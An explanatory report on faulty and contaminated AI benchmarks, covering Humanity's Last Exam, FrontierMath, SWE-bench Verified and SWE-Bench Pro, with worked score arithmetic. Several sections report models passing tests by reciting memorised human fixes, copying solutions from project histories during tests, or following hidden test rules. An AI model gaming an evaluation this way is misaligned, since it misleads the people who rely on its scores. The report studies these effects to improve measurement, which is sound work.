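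These numbers do not mean that 73% of the exam is faulty, because the team also repaired the authors' justifications, which don't affect scoring, and a question it could not verify may still be sound. For most of the humanities and engineering questions that failed the first check, the team marked the answers as uncertain rather than wrong. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, where answers are easier to settle, it judged more than a third of the answers to such questions to be wrong.

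The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many faults mattered. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions. Its last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or reference answer Zhai and colleagues changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after repairs | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
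| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues put the gain on the whole set at 7 to 10 points. For most of the models, this is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions alone, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the set. That share is close to FutureHouse's estimate and to the makers' higher one. The figures agree less closely than they appear to, because Zhai and colleagues' audit covered every subject and some of the uncertain questions are presumably faulty too.

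Alibaba develops the Qwen models, so its staff were correcting a test on which their own company competes. The results show no obvious favouritism. Qwen3-Max gained about as much as the other models, and no model in the table overtook another. The team has published the repaired questions with notes on each change, so outsiders can check them.

A different bias could favour every model. The auditors treated disagreement between the models and the reference answer as a warning sign, but this check would miss questions where the models gave the same wrong answer as the reference. Such an audit finds faults that lower scores more easily than faults that raise them, so part of the gain in scores may come from the method.

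Faulty questions also make models look overconfident, because a model that is confident in a correct answer gets scored as confident in a wrong one. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28 after the repairs. Faulty questions may therefore explain some of the very large calibration errors that the exam's makers reported for earlier models.

### What faulty questions do to a score

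Let r be the faulty share of a benchmark, a the model's accuracy on sound items, and f its pass rate on faulty ones. The model's score is then

S = (1 − r)a + rf.

Models usually get some faulty questions marked correct. A model may guess what the question writer meant, or it may repeat the writer's mistake. FutureHouse noticed that AI search tools often give the wrong answer of one hour to the ampoule question because of a misleading presentation slide on the web, and the benchmark would mark that answer correct. In programming benchmarks, tests that check too little can also pass bad code.

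On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 had a score S of 33.4% on the original questions and a pass rate f of 14.4% on the ones that the auditors later changed. With r at 26%, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40% on the unchanged questions, yet GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% of the repaired questions correctly. The gap is wider for Grok 4.1, at about 24% on the unchanged questions and 43% on the repaired ones.

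The repaired questions were easier than the others, which is consistent with the selection effect. Sound questions had to be hard to get into the exam, but an easy question could get in if its listed answer was wrong. Another possible explanation is that the unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, and any faults among them would lower the scores. The auditors may also have favoured the models' answers when they made repairs.

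Faulty items limit how high a model can score. If a fraction r of the items is faulty and a model passes a fraction f of those, it scores 1 − r + rf when it solves every sound item. With 30% of the items faulty, the highest possible score is 70% for a model that passes none of the faulty items and 73% for one that passes a tenth of them.

Near the cap, large improvements look small. On the benchmark with a cap of 70%, a model that fails 10% of the sound items scores 63%. If its successor fails only 2% of them, it makes a fifth as many real mistakes, but its score rises only to 68.6%. About 96% of the new model's failures would be on faulty items, but someone who didn't know about the faults would think that it still could not do almost a third of the tasks.

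Rankings are often less affected. The gap between two models, A and B, is

S_A − S_B = (1 − r)(a_A − a_B) + r(f_A − f_B).

If both models pass faulty items at the same rate, the last term is zero and the better model still comes first, but with a smaller lead. If 30% of items are faulty, a true lead of 5 points (80% to 75%) shrinks to 3.5 points. The weaker model can overtake the better one only if it passes at least 12 percentage points more of the faulty items. That could happen if the benchmark's wrong answers were in the weaker model's training data but not in the better model's.

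A smaller lead is also harder to tell from luck. A benchmark with 42% faulty items needs roughly three times as many items as a sound one to show the same difference between two models equally clearly.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models with higher scores also tended to pass more of the faulty questions, which helps explain why their ranking stayed the same after the repairs. Some gaps between models still changed a good deal. Qwen3-Max led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.1 points on the original questions but by only 1.8 after the repairs.

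### The second version of FrontierMath

FrontierMath had better protection against errors than most benchmarks. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and expert reviewers checked every problem, according to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*. The paper mentions no rule that models had to fail a problem before it was included. To test the reviews, Epoch AI had other experts check a random sample, and they found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

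Later estimates were not much higher. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors at release. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found two faulty problems in Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath. The grader for one of them was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five versions of OpenAI's models that had solved this problem but received no credit. Since the private set had only 48 problems, the mistake lowered each model's score by about 2 percentage points.

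Then Epoch AI began using AI to review the whole benchmark. By May the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, most of these warnings were probably valid, and people would check them before any scores changed. Epoch AI released the second version on 12 June 2026, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, which left 338.

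The hardest problems had a lower fault rate than the easier ones. Epoch AI found faults in 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 (38%), compared with 128 of the 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%). However, the Tier 4 faults were harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers.

If problems in the early sample were faulty as often as the rest, the second human reviewers caught only about one fault in eight. They may have followed the author's solution step by step instead of solving the problem themselves, which makes it easy to accept the author's mistakes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", and small errors are easy to overlook.

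Models can help find faulty problems because they can attempt every problem from scratch, many times over, but they had to become good at the problems first. When FrontierMath appeared, no model could solve more than 2% of it, so a model's disagreement with a reference answer was almost no evidence of a fault. Disagreement is strong evidence when the model solves 90% of the sound problems. By the same arithmetic as for the filter, if 42% of the problems are faulty and such a model matches none of their reference answers, about 88% of the problems it misses will be faulty. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate questions, an auditor could find all 50 faulty ones by checking only the 145 that the models had missed.

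The corrections raised all scores and left the rankings similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, had the highest scores on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The effect of the corrections on any one model's score is harder to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting firm that collected figures from several leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) gives a similar figure for the new version, about 75%. Digital Applied attributes most of the rise to the corrections, but they probably do not account for all of it. If GPT-5.5 solved 72.5% of the sound problems and none of the faulty 38%, it should have scored 45% on the old version, about 10 points more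 than it did. The standard error on 48 problems is about 7 points, so chance may explain the difference. The two runs may also have used different settings, or the corrected problems may be easier than the others, as they were in Humanity's Last Exam.

The faulty problems had made the models look weaker than they were. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Since 43% of those problems were faulty, it solved about 87% of the sound ones if it passed none of the faulty ones. If it passed 15% of the faulty ones, a rate within the range for Humanity's Last Exam, it solved about 76% of the sound ones.

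Epoch AI had run into the same problem in its October 2025 analysis. Across every model run it had, 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%, had been solved at least once. It estimated that those models would solve no more than 70% even with unlimited runs. Assuming that 10% of the problems were faulty, it concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. But if errors were as common in the private problems as in the rest, about 124 of the 290 were faulty. In that case, most of the 125 problems that no model had solved were faulty, unless the models had passed at least half of the faulty ones.

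Here too, AI-assisted review works less well for mistakes that both the models and the question's author make. Epoch AI has since built a benchmark from 68 unsolved problems, so it has no reference answers that could be wrong. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, checks each solution instead, although Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* warns that the translations of the problems into Lean may contain errors.

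## Why did OpenAI endorse two coding benchmarks and then abandon them?

In coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a faulty test can make a result wrong, just as a wrong reference answer can. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaner version of SWE-bench. In February 2026 it stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. Both times, reviewers had found serious faults in a large share of the tasks they examined. The faults had been there from the start, but they mattered less when models also failed most of the sound tasks.

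### Three reviews for every task

OpenAI made Verified because it thought that SWE-bench underestimated models. In one task from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, a user complains that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test passes only if the repaired function warns users that the setting is "deprecated", meaning that the project plans to remove it. The warning must also match the wording that the programmers settled on while discussing the fix, but the model never sees that discussion.

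The 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if any one reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to the description in 38.3%, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall. It chose the 500 tasks in Verified from the roughly 540 left. With the best public harness, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The Verified tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible ones.

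### The faults that the reviewers missed

By February 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

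In 49 of these tasks, the tests were overly strict because they required a particular way of writing the fix that the description didn't mention. One such task comes from Pylint, which checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to show each variable's declared type. The programmer who made the change put part of it in a new function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. If a model's patch draws the diagrams correctly but has no function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything.

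Another 26 tasks had underspecified prompts, meaning that their tests check for behaviour the description leaves out and a reader could not reasonably infer. One SymPy task concerns nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a in modular arithmetic. The human fix dealt with three bug reports and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one, about a missing solution at zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

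The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% would mean that it had solved about 97% of the other 418 tasks. The true figure is probably lower, because models do pass some faulty tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible, apparently with help from training data about the projects. If a model scoring 80.9% passed 31 of the 82, it solved about 89% of the others. The 16% is also a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Few of those can have tests that reject most correct patches, but some may have tests that accept bad ones.

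### Why project histories produce faulty tasks

Programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm that one particular change works. They can settle details in conversation, and their colleagues already know what the new function is called. A benchmark uses these tests outside that setting to judge other people's solutions.

SWE-bench's makers ran the tests before and after the human fix, but that doesn't show whether a test is fair. A test that accepts only the human fix will fail before it and pass after it, just as a fair test does, and so will a test that accepts a half-finished fix. To tell them apart, someone has to write a different correct solution, or a plausible wrong one, and run the tests on it.

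*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from project histories. Two AI systems, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol, looked for tasks whose tests rejected valid fixes. Both confirmed this fault in 963 of 2,265 tasks, or 43%. The auditors tried to repair tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description without revealing the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed their checks.

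Scale AI tried to prevent such faults when it built SWE-Bench Pro. Its head of research, Bing Liu, agreed with OpenAI's criticisms of Verified and called them "core motivations" for the new benchmark, as Sawers (2026) reported in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, sometimes with the names and inputs of the functions the model had to write. But the tasks and tests still came from project histories, and the tasks were larger. The average human fix changed 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in SWE-bench, so the tests could depend on more details.

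OpenAI recommended Pro mainly because models showed fewer signs of having memorised its solutions. The announcement mentions no comparable review of Pro's tests. CAIS also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro because the leading models were approaching Verified's ceiling.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

For Pro, OpenAI first ran an automatic filter over the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as faulty, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both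 figures exclude any faulty tasks among them.

Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts turned up again, along with two other kinds of fault. Some prompts were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions an OpenLibrary task whose description asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

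Other tasks had low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested change. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a project called Flipt. The task is to add a cache, which keeps copies of data for quick access. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other three faults usually lower them. The two reviews differed most on how common low coverage was. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

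### Can a competitor judge the test?

OpenAI stood to gain from Pro's removal. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had included Pro in an index of coding agents, where OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that Codex then rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, held the record on Pro at 80.3%, according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*. OpenAI published its audit the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack notes in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

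Meta, another rival of OpenAI, took a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025, when OpenAI was already winding down its work with Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). The deal can't easily explain OpenAI's change of mind, because OpenAI recommended Pro eight months later.

OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders cannot check them, though they can compare the totals with other audits.

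Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, audited Pro in May, before OpenAI did. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran 10 model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the task. Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve was comparing a rival's product with its own, and 30 tasks is a small sample. But a separate quality check in *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also favoured DeepSWE. A language model scored each task's tests, and 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (97%) met the required standard, compared with 461 of Pro's 731 (63%).

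*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a paper from Purdue University, examined both benchmarks that OpenAI had abandoned. The researchers showed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass. They flagged a task as overly strict only if both models answered no. On tasks with a known answer, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro, though more than half of the flagged Pro tasks got the milder of two grades. On Verified, it flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best entries had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved.

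Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the strict tests on Verified and reran them on 2,186 patches that had failed. This time 61% passed, though some of those may still be wrong, because looser tests also accept more bad code. When the researchers had Claude loosen the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The study also relies partly on OpenAI, whose 2024 reviews supplied many of the known answers.

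Scale AI found faults in its own benchmark, and rivalry is a poor explanation for that finding. In October 2026, Scale AI and the company Reflection AI published a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that AI audits had flagged. When an engineer rewrote a task description, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix had to solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed another 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

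That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because many of the repairs changed only the grading software. Some scripts ran a whole project's tests and exhausted the computer's memory. Faults in the descriptions or tests affected 212 tasks, or 29%. In 141 of these, the tests required something that the description didn't state. In 22, the description gave away part of the solution, which is not one of OpenAI's four types of fault. The definitions differ too much for the close match between the percentages to mean much, but the company with the most reason to defend Pro found faults in about as many tasks as OpenAI had.

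### How models pass faulty tasks

Claude Fable 5's score of 80.3% on Pro means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. If 30% of the tasks, or 219, were faulty, it must have passed at least 75 of them, even if all 144 failures were on faulty tasks. Those 75 are about a third of the faulty tasks and one in eight of all its passes. The table repeats the calculation with the results of OpenAI's two reviews.

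| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Fewest that the model can have passed | 56 (28%) | 105 (42%) |
| Tasks with low coverage as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes on other faulty tasks | 26 | 36 |

There are too few tasks with low-coverage tests to explain all the passes. Even if the model passed every one of them, it also passed at least 26 or 36 tasks whose main fault was a strict test or a vague or misleading prompt. Scale counted 34 tasks with insufficient tests, close to the agents' figure. Low coverage may explain slightly more passes than the table shows, because the engineers often found several faults in one task and low coverage could be a secondary fault.

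All these figures assume that the model solved every sound task. With 30% of tasks faulty, a model that solved 95% of the sound ones must have passed 46% of the faulty ones, and a model that solved 90% must have passed 58%. The 95% figure seems more likely, because GPT-5.6 Sol solves 95.5% of the tasks on Scale's repaired benchmark and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%.

Models can still pass some faulty tasks. When a test requires one of several reasonable choices, a model may happen to make the same choice as the programmer, especially if the project has clear conventions. On Verified, the 30 best entries passed an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the other tasks, so a pass rate of a third or more on Pro's faulty tasks is not surprising. Models may also have passed some faulty tasks on both benchmarks by remembering the human fix, and some on Pro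 by copying it during the test.

Faulty tests can make scores too high or too low, and the overall effect is unclear. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that strict tests made each of the 30 best entries on Verified lose credit for between 33 and 60 tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS, a tool other researchers built to add tests that catch bad patches, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. That is an average of about 73 for each of the 30 entries, so weak tests may have raised scores by more than strict tests lowered them. All 30 entries also changed rank. But the added tests can be too strict as well. Before their main experiment, the tool's developers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the human fix.

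### What companies report now

OpenAI did not name a replacement for Pro, but it asked for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models. DeepSWE fits that description. According to Epoch AI, which publishes DeepSWE results, the benchmark has 113 original tasks in five programming languages, with hand-written checks of what a program does rather than how it is written.

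Companies still use Pro. Dan and colleagues wrote in October that its scores were still common in model announcements. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads the Scale Labs leaderboard for the original version with 61.5%. The repaired version is already nearly saturated. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of its 642 tasks, and even the weakest of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested solves 87.2%. They also offer a set of 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, though each task is worth about two percentage points.

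Some companies now also report results on their own tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave the model's score on Pro, with a note about possible memorisation. It also reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, where the only comparison was with its own GPT-5.4, at 68.5%. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with results on its own CursorBench. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside these companies can check such numbers. Private tasks are harder for models to memorise, but outsiders can't audit them as they audited Verified and Pro.

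## How much of a score comes from having seen the answers?

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tests and because leading models could recite parts of the benchmark, including some of the human-written fixes. Later studies agree that such contamination is common but disagree on how many points it adds. When researchers replace familiar items with new or altered ones, current models score 6 to 24 points lower on some benchmarks and about the same on others.

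### How items reach the training data

Language models learn largely from the public web, and many benchmarks come from there too. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes several ways benchmark items end up online. Some were there before the benchmark existed, such as the competition problems in AIME 2024 and the bug reports in SWE-bench. Others appeared later, because online quizzes and newer benchmarks reused items from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and blogs and research papers quoted items from GPQA as examples. A company can therefore train a model on benchmark items without downloading the benchmark.

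Some contamination comes from mistakes in preparing data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data, because the researchers had drawn both from the same pool. Their contamination check had skipped that pool because they assumed only the test used it. Removing the shared questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model.

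Synthetic data can also expose a model to benchmark material. Developers use language models to write training material, often by rewording existing text, so a benchmark item in that text can end up in the training data in many versions. Companies also train models on simulated tasks with automatic graders, and they buy some of these tasks from outside suppliers. A supplier can make tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark without copying any of its items. Outsiders rarely see these tasks, so there is little evidence on how closely they resemble benchmarks.

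### Memory, background knowledge and practice

If a model can write out test items that weren't in its prompt, it almost certainly trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, which have been trained on raw text but not yet trained further to become chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one task from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, then wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, reproducing the typo "examble". In all, it recited 96.3% of HumanEval word for word, compared with 9.1% for a DeepSeek model.

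Models can also benefit from partial knowledge. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests require a setting called edit_only that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a remark that Django, the web software involved, may have added this setting around version 4.1. That information is in Django's public release notes, and a programmer who follows the project might remember it too.

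Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to follow rules from hidden benchmark tests that public documents would not explain. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which are not in the task. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so this example proves little by itself. But R40 Research, which first reported the pattern, found that the model kept following hidden rules even when an edited task contradicted them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the study and reports signs of hidden rules in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous Kimi model.

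Practice on similar tasks is different, because the model never sees the test. It is allowed, and it may build real skill, as past papers help a student. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied a borderline case using "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then tested it on the other half.

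On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles did not improve, so the training may have taught the model only how to do MuSR. But Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show any gain. On MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, accuracy on the unseen half rose from 46.4% to 53.6%. Scores on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, also rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the training on MBPP apparently taught the model something about programming.

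### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for text from the benchmark, such as a shared run of 13 words. This requires access to the data, which few companies give to outsiders, and it misses reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues instead searched Olmo 3's data by meaning and used a language model to confirm the matches. They found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item and 76% of the items from CodeForces, a programming competition site. When they tried the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have described, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

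Exact copies can get through as well. The same search found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since corrected the error. The figure for MBPP is less alarming, because one of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain functions that do this.

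Benchmark makers can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their test files so that developers can search for it and leave those files out of training. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on a document containing it. The method depends on developers using the filter, and people who quote a question in a blog post usually leave out the string. A model that cannot reproduce the string may still have seen the questions.

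Another test gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest, such as a missing answer option. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. They still guessed some of the new questions' options correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ by one word, has a similar problem. All four base models in the recitation experiment appeared to have memorized 13% to 14% of it, but a model that sees one sentence of a pair can often write the other without having memorized it.

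To check whether a model has memorised the answer to a coding task, researchers can compare its patch with the human fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports little similarity on its own tasks, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely but does not rule out subtler help from memory. It also notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. Some statistical tests check whether a model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the words in a text, but *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that most commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

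A model that has memorised the exact text of a question should score lower when the question is reworded. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU questions in their original form and in versions that referred to the subject indirectly. Average accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by as much as 20 points. Some of that fall may have occurred because the indirect questions were harder to understand. Rewording can also miss contamination, because a model that has learned the answer may still recognise the reworded question.

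The last method compares a model's scores on old items with its scores on items written after its training ended. An early example was GSM1k in 2024, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did worse on it than on the originals. This comparison works only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. New items are also scarce. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that the training data of some leading models runs to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of fresh coding tasks. The sources it examined give no training cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, so researchers must first estimate the date.

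### How OpenAI tested three companies' models

For its February 2026 study, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identification code, description, human fix and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried to get the other model to reveal what it knew. It could vary its questions and the model's standing instructions, and even write the first words of the model's reply.
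3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier turns to adjust its approach.
4. For each "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that the company published.

All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break, Gemini described the problem and gave the exact change that fixed it. The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the human fix had deleted those lines. They were in the old version of the file, which a model can read during the test.

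OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks that each model could recall. It also left out reasoning models and acknowledged that the three models it tested probably differed in ability, so the study can't be used to rank the companies. The same procedure found some contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, but no model reproduced a complete human-written fix.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives contamination rates for SWE-bench Verified. Human experts showed each model the task description a little at a time and checked its answers for details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model showed clear signs of contamination on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

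OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks. A good programmer might guess a few unstated details, like the name edit_only, but 31 successes suggest that the model had other information. If it would have failed all 31 without that information, memory added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500 tasks. The true figure could be higher if memory also helped on other tasks, or lower if the model guessed some of the 31 correctly.

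### From recall to points

A model may be able to recite an item that it would have solved anyway. Suppose that a share e of the items was in the training data, and that the model passes a share a₁ of those. If it would have passed a share a₀ of the same items without having seen them, contamination adds

e(a₁ − a₀)

to the score. Researchers can estimate e by testing recall, but they cannot observe a₀ in a finished model. If a model has memorised 18% of the items and would have solved 80% of them anyway, memory adds at most 3.6 points. For a weaker model that would have solved only 30% of them, it adds up to 12.6. The same contamination can therefore help a weak model more than a strong one.

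ERNIE's results show how much the estimate depends on a₀. The researchers recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. But this method assumes that a₀ is zero, meaning that a model would have solved none of the recited items without having seen them. On GSM8K, where ERNIE recited 80.1% of the items, its score fell 74 points, from 91.2% to 17.2%. Those figures imply that it solved about 92% of the items it recited and 86% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard and ERNIE had never seen the second, contamination added only about 5 points to its score. The true figure could be higher, because ERNIE may also have trained on items that it did not recite.

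Experiments can directly measure the effect of having seen the answers by training one version of a model with the test items and another without them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six benchmarks to the training data of a small Qwen model. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on a similar amount of clean data. On AIME 2025, the score nearly doubled, from 21.7% to 40.0%. But a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of ordinary training helped more than seeing the answers.

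*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used multiple-choice programming tasks in which only private information identified the right option. For each model, one version learned the answers to half of the tasks, and a second version learned the answers to the other half. Across two models and two programming languages, seeing an answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was almost the same after rewording, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. Since nobody could solve these tasks by reasoning, the figures do not carry over directly to ordinary benchmarks.

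*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different effect from rewording. The researchers trained very small models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Ten copies made little difference, while about 100 brought scores close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero. These models had memorised long solutions without learning the mathematics, whereas Singh's models only had to learn which option was correct. Extra training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies, so a few stray test problems in a large model's data may do less damage.

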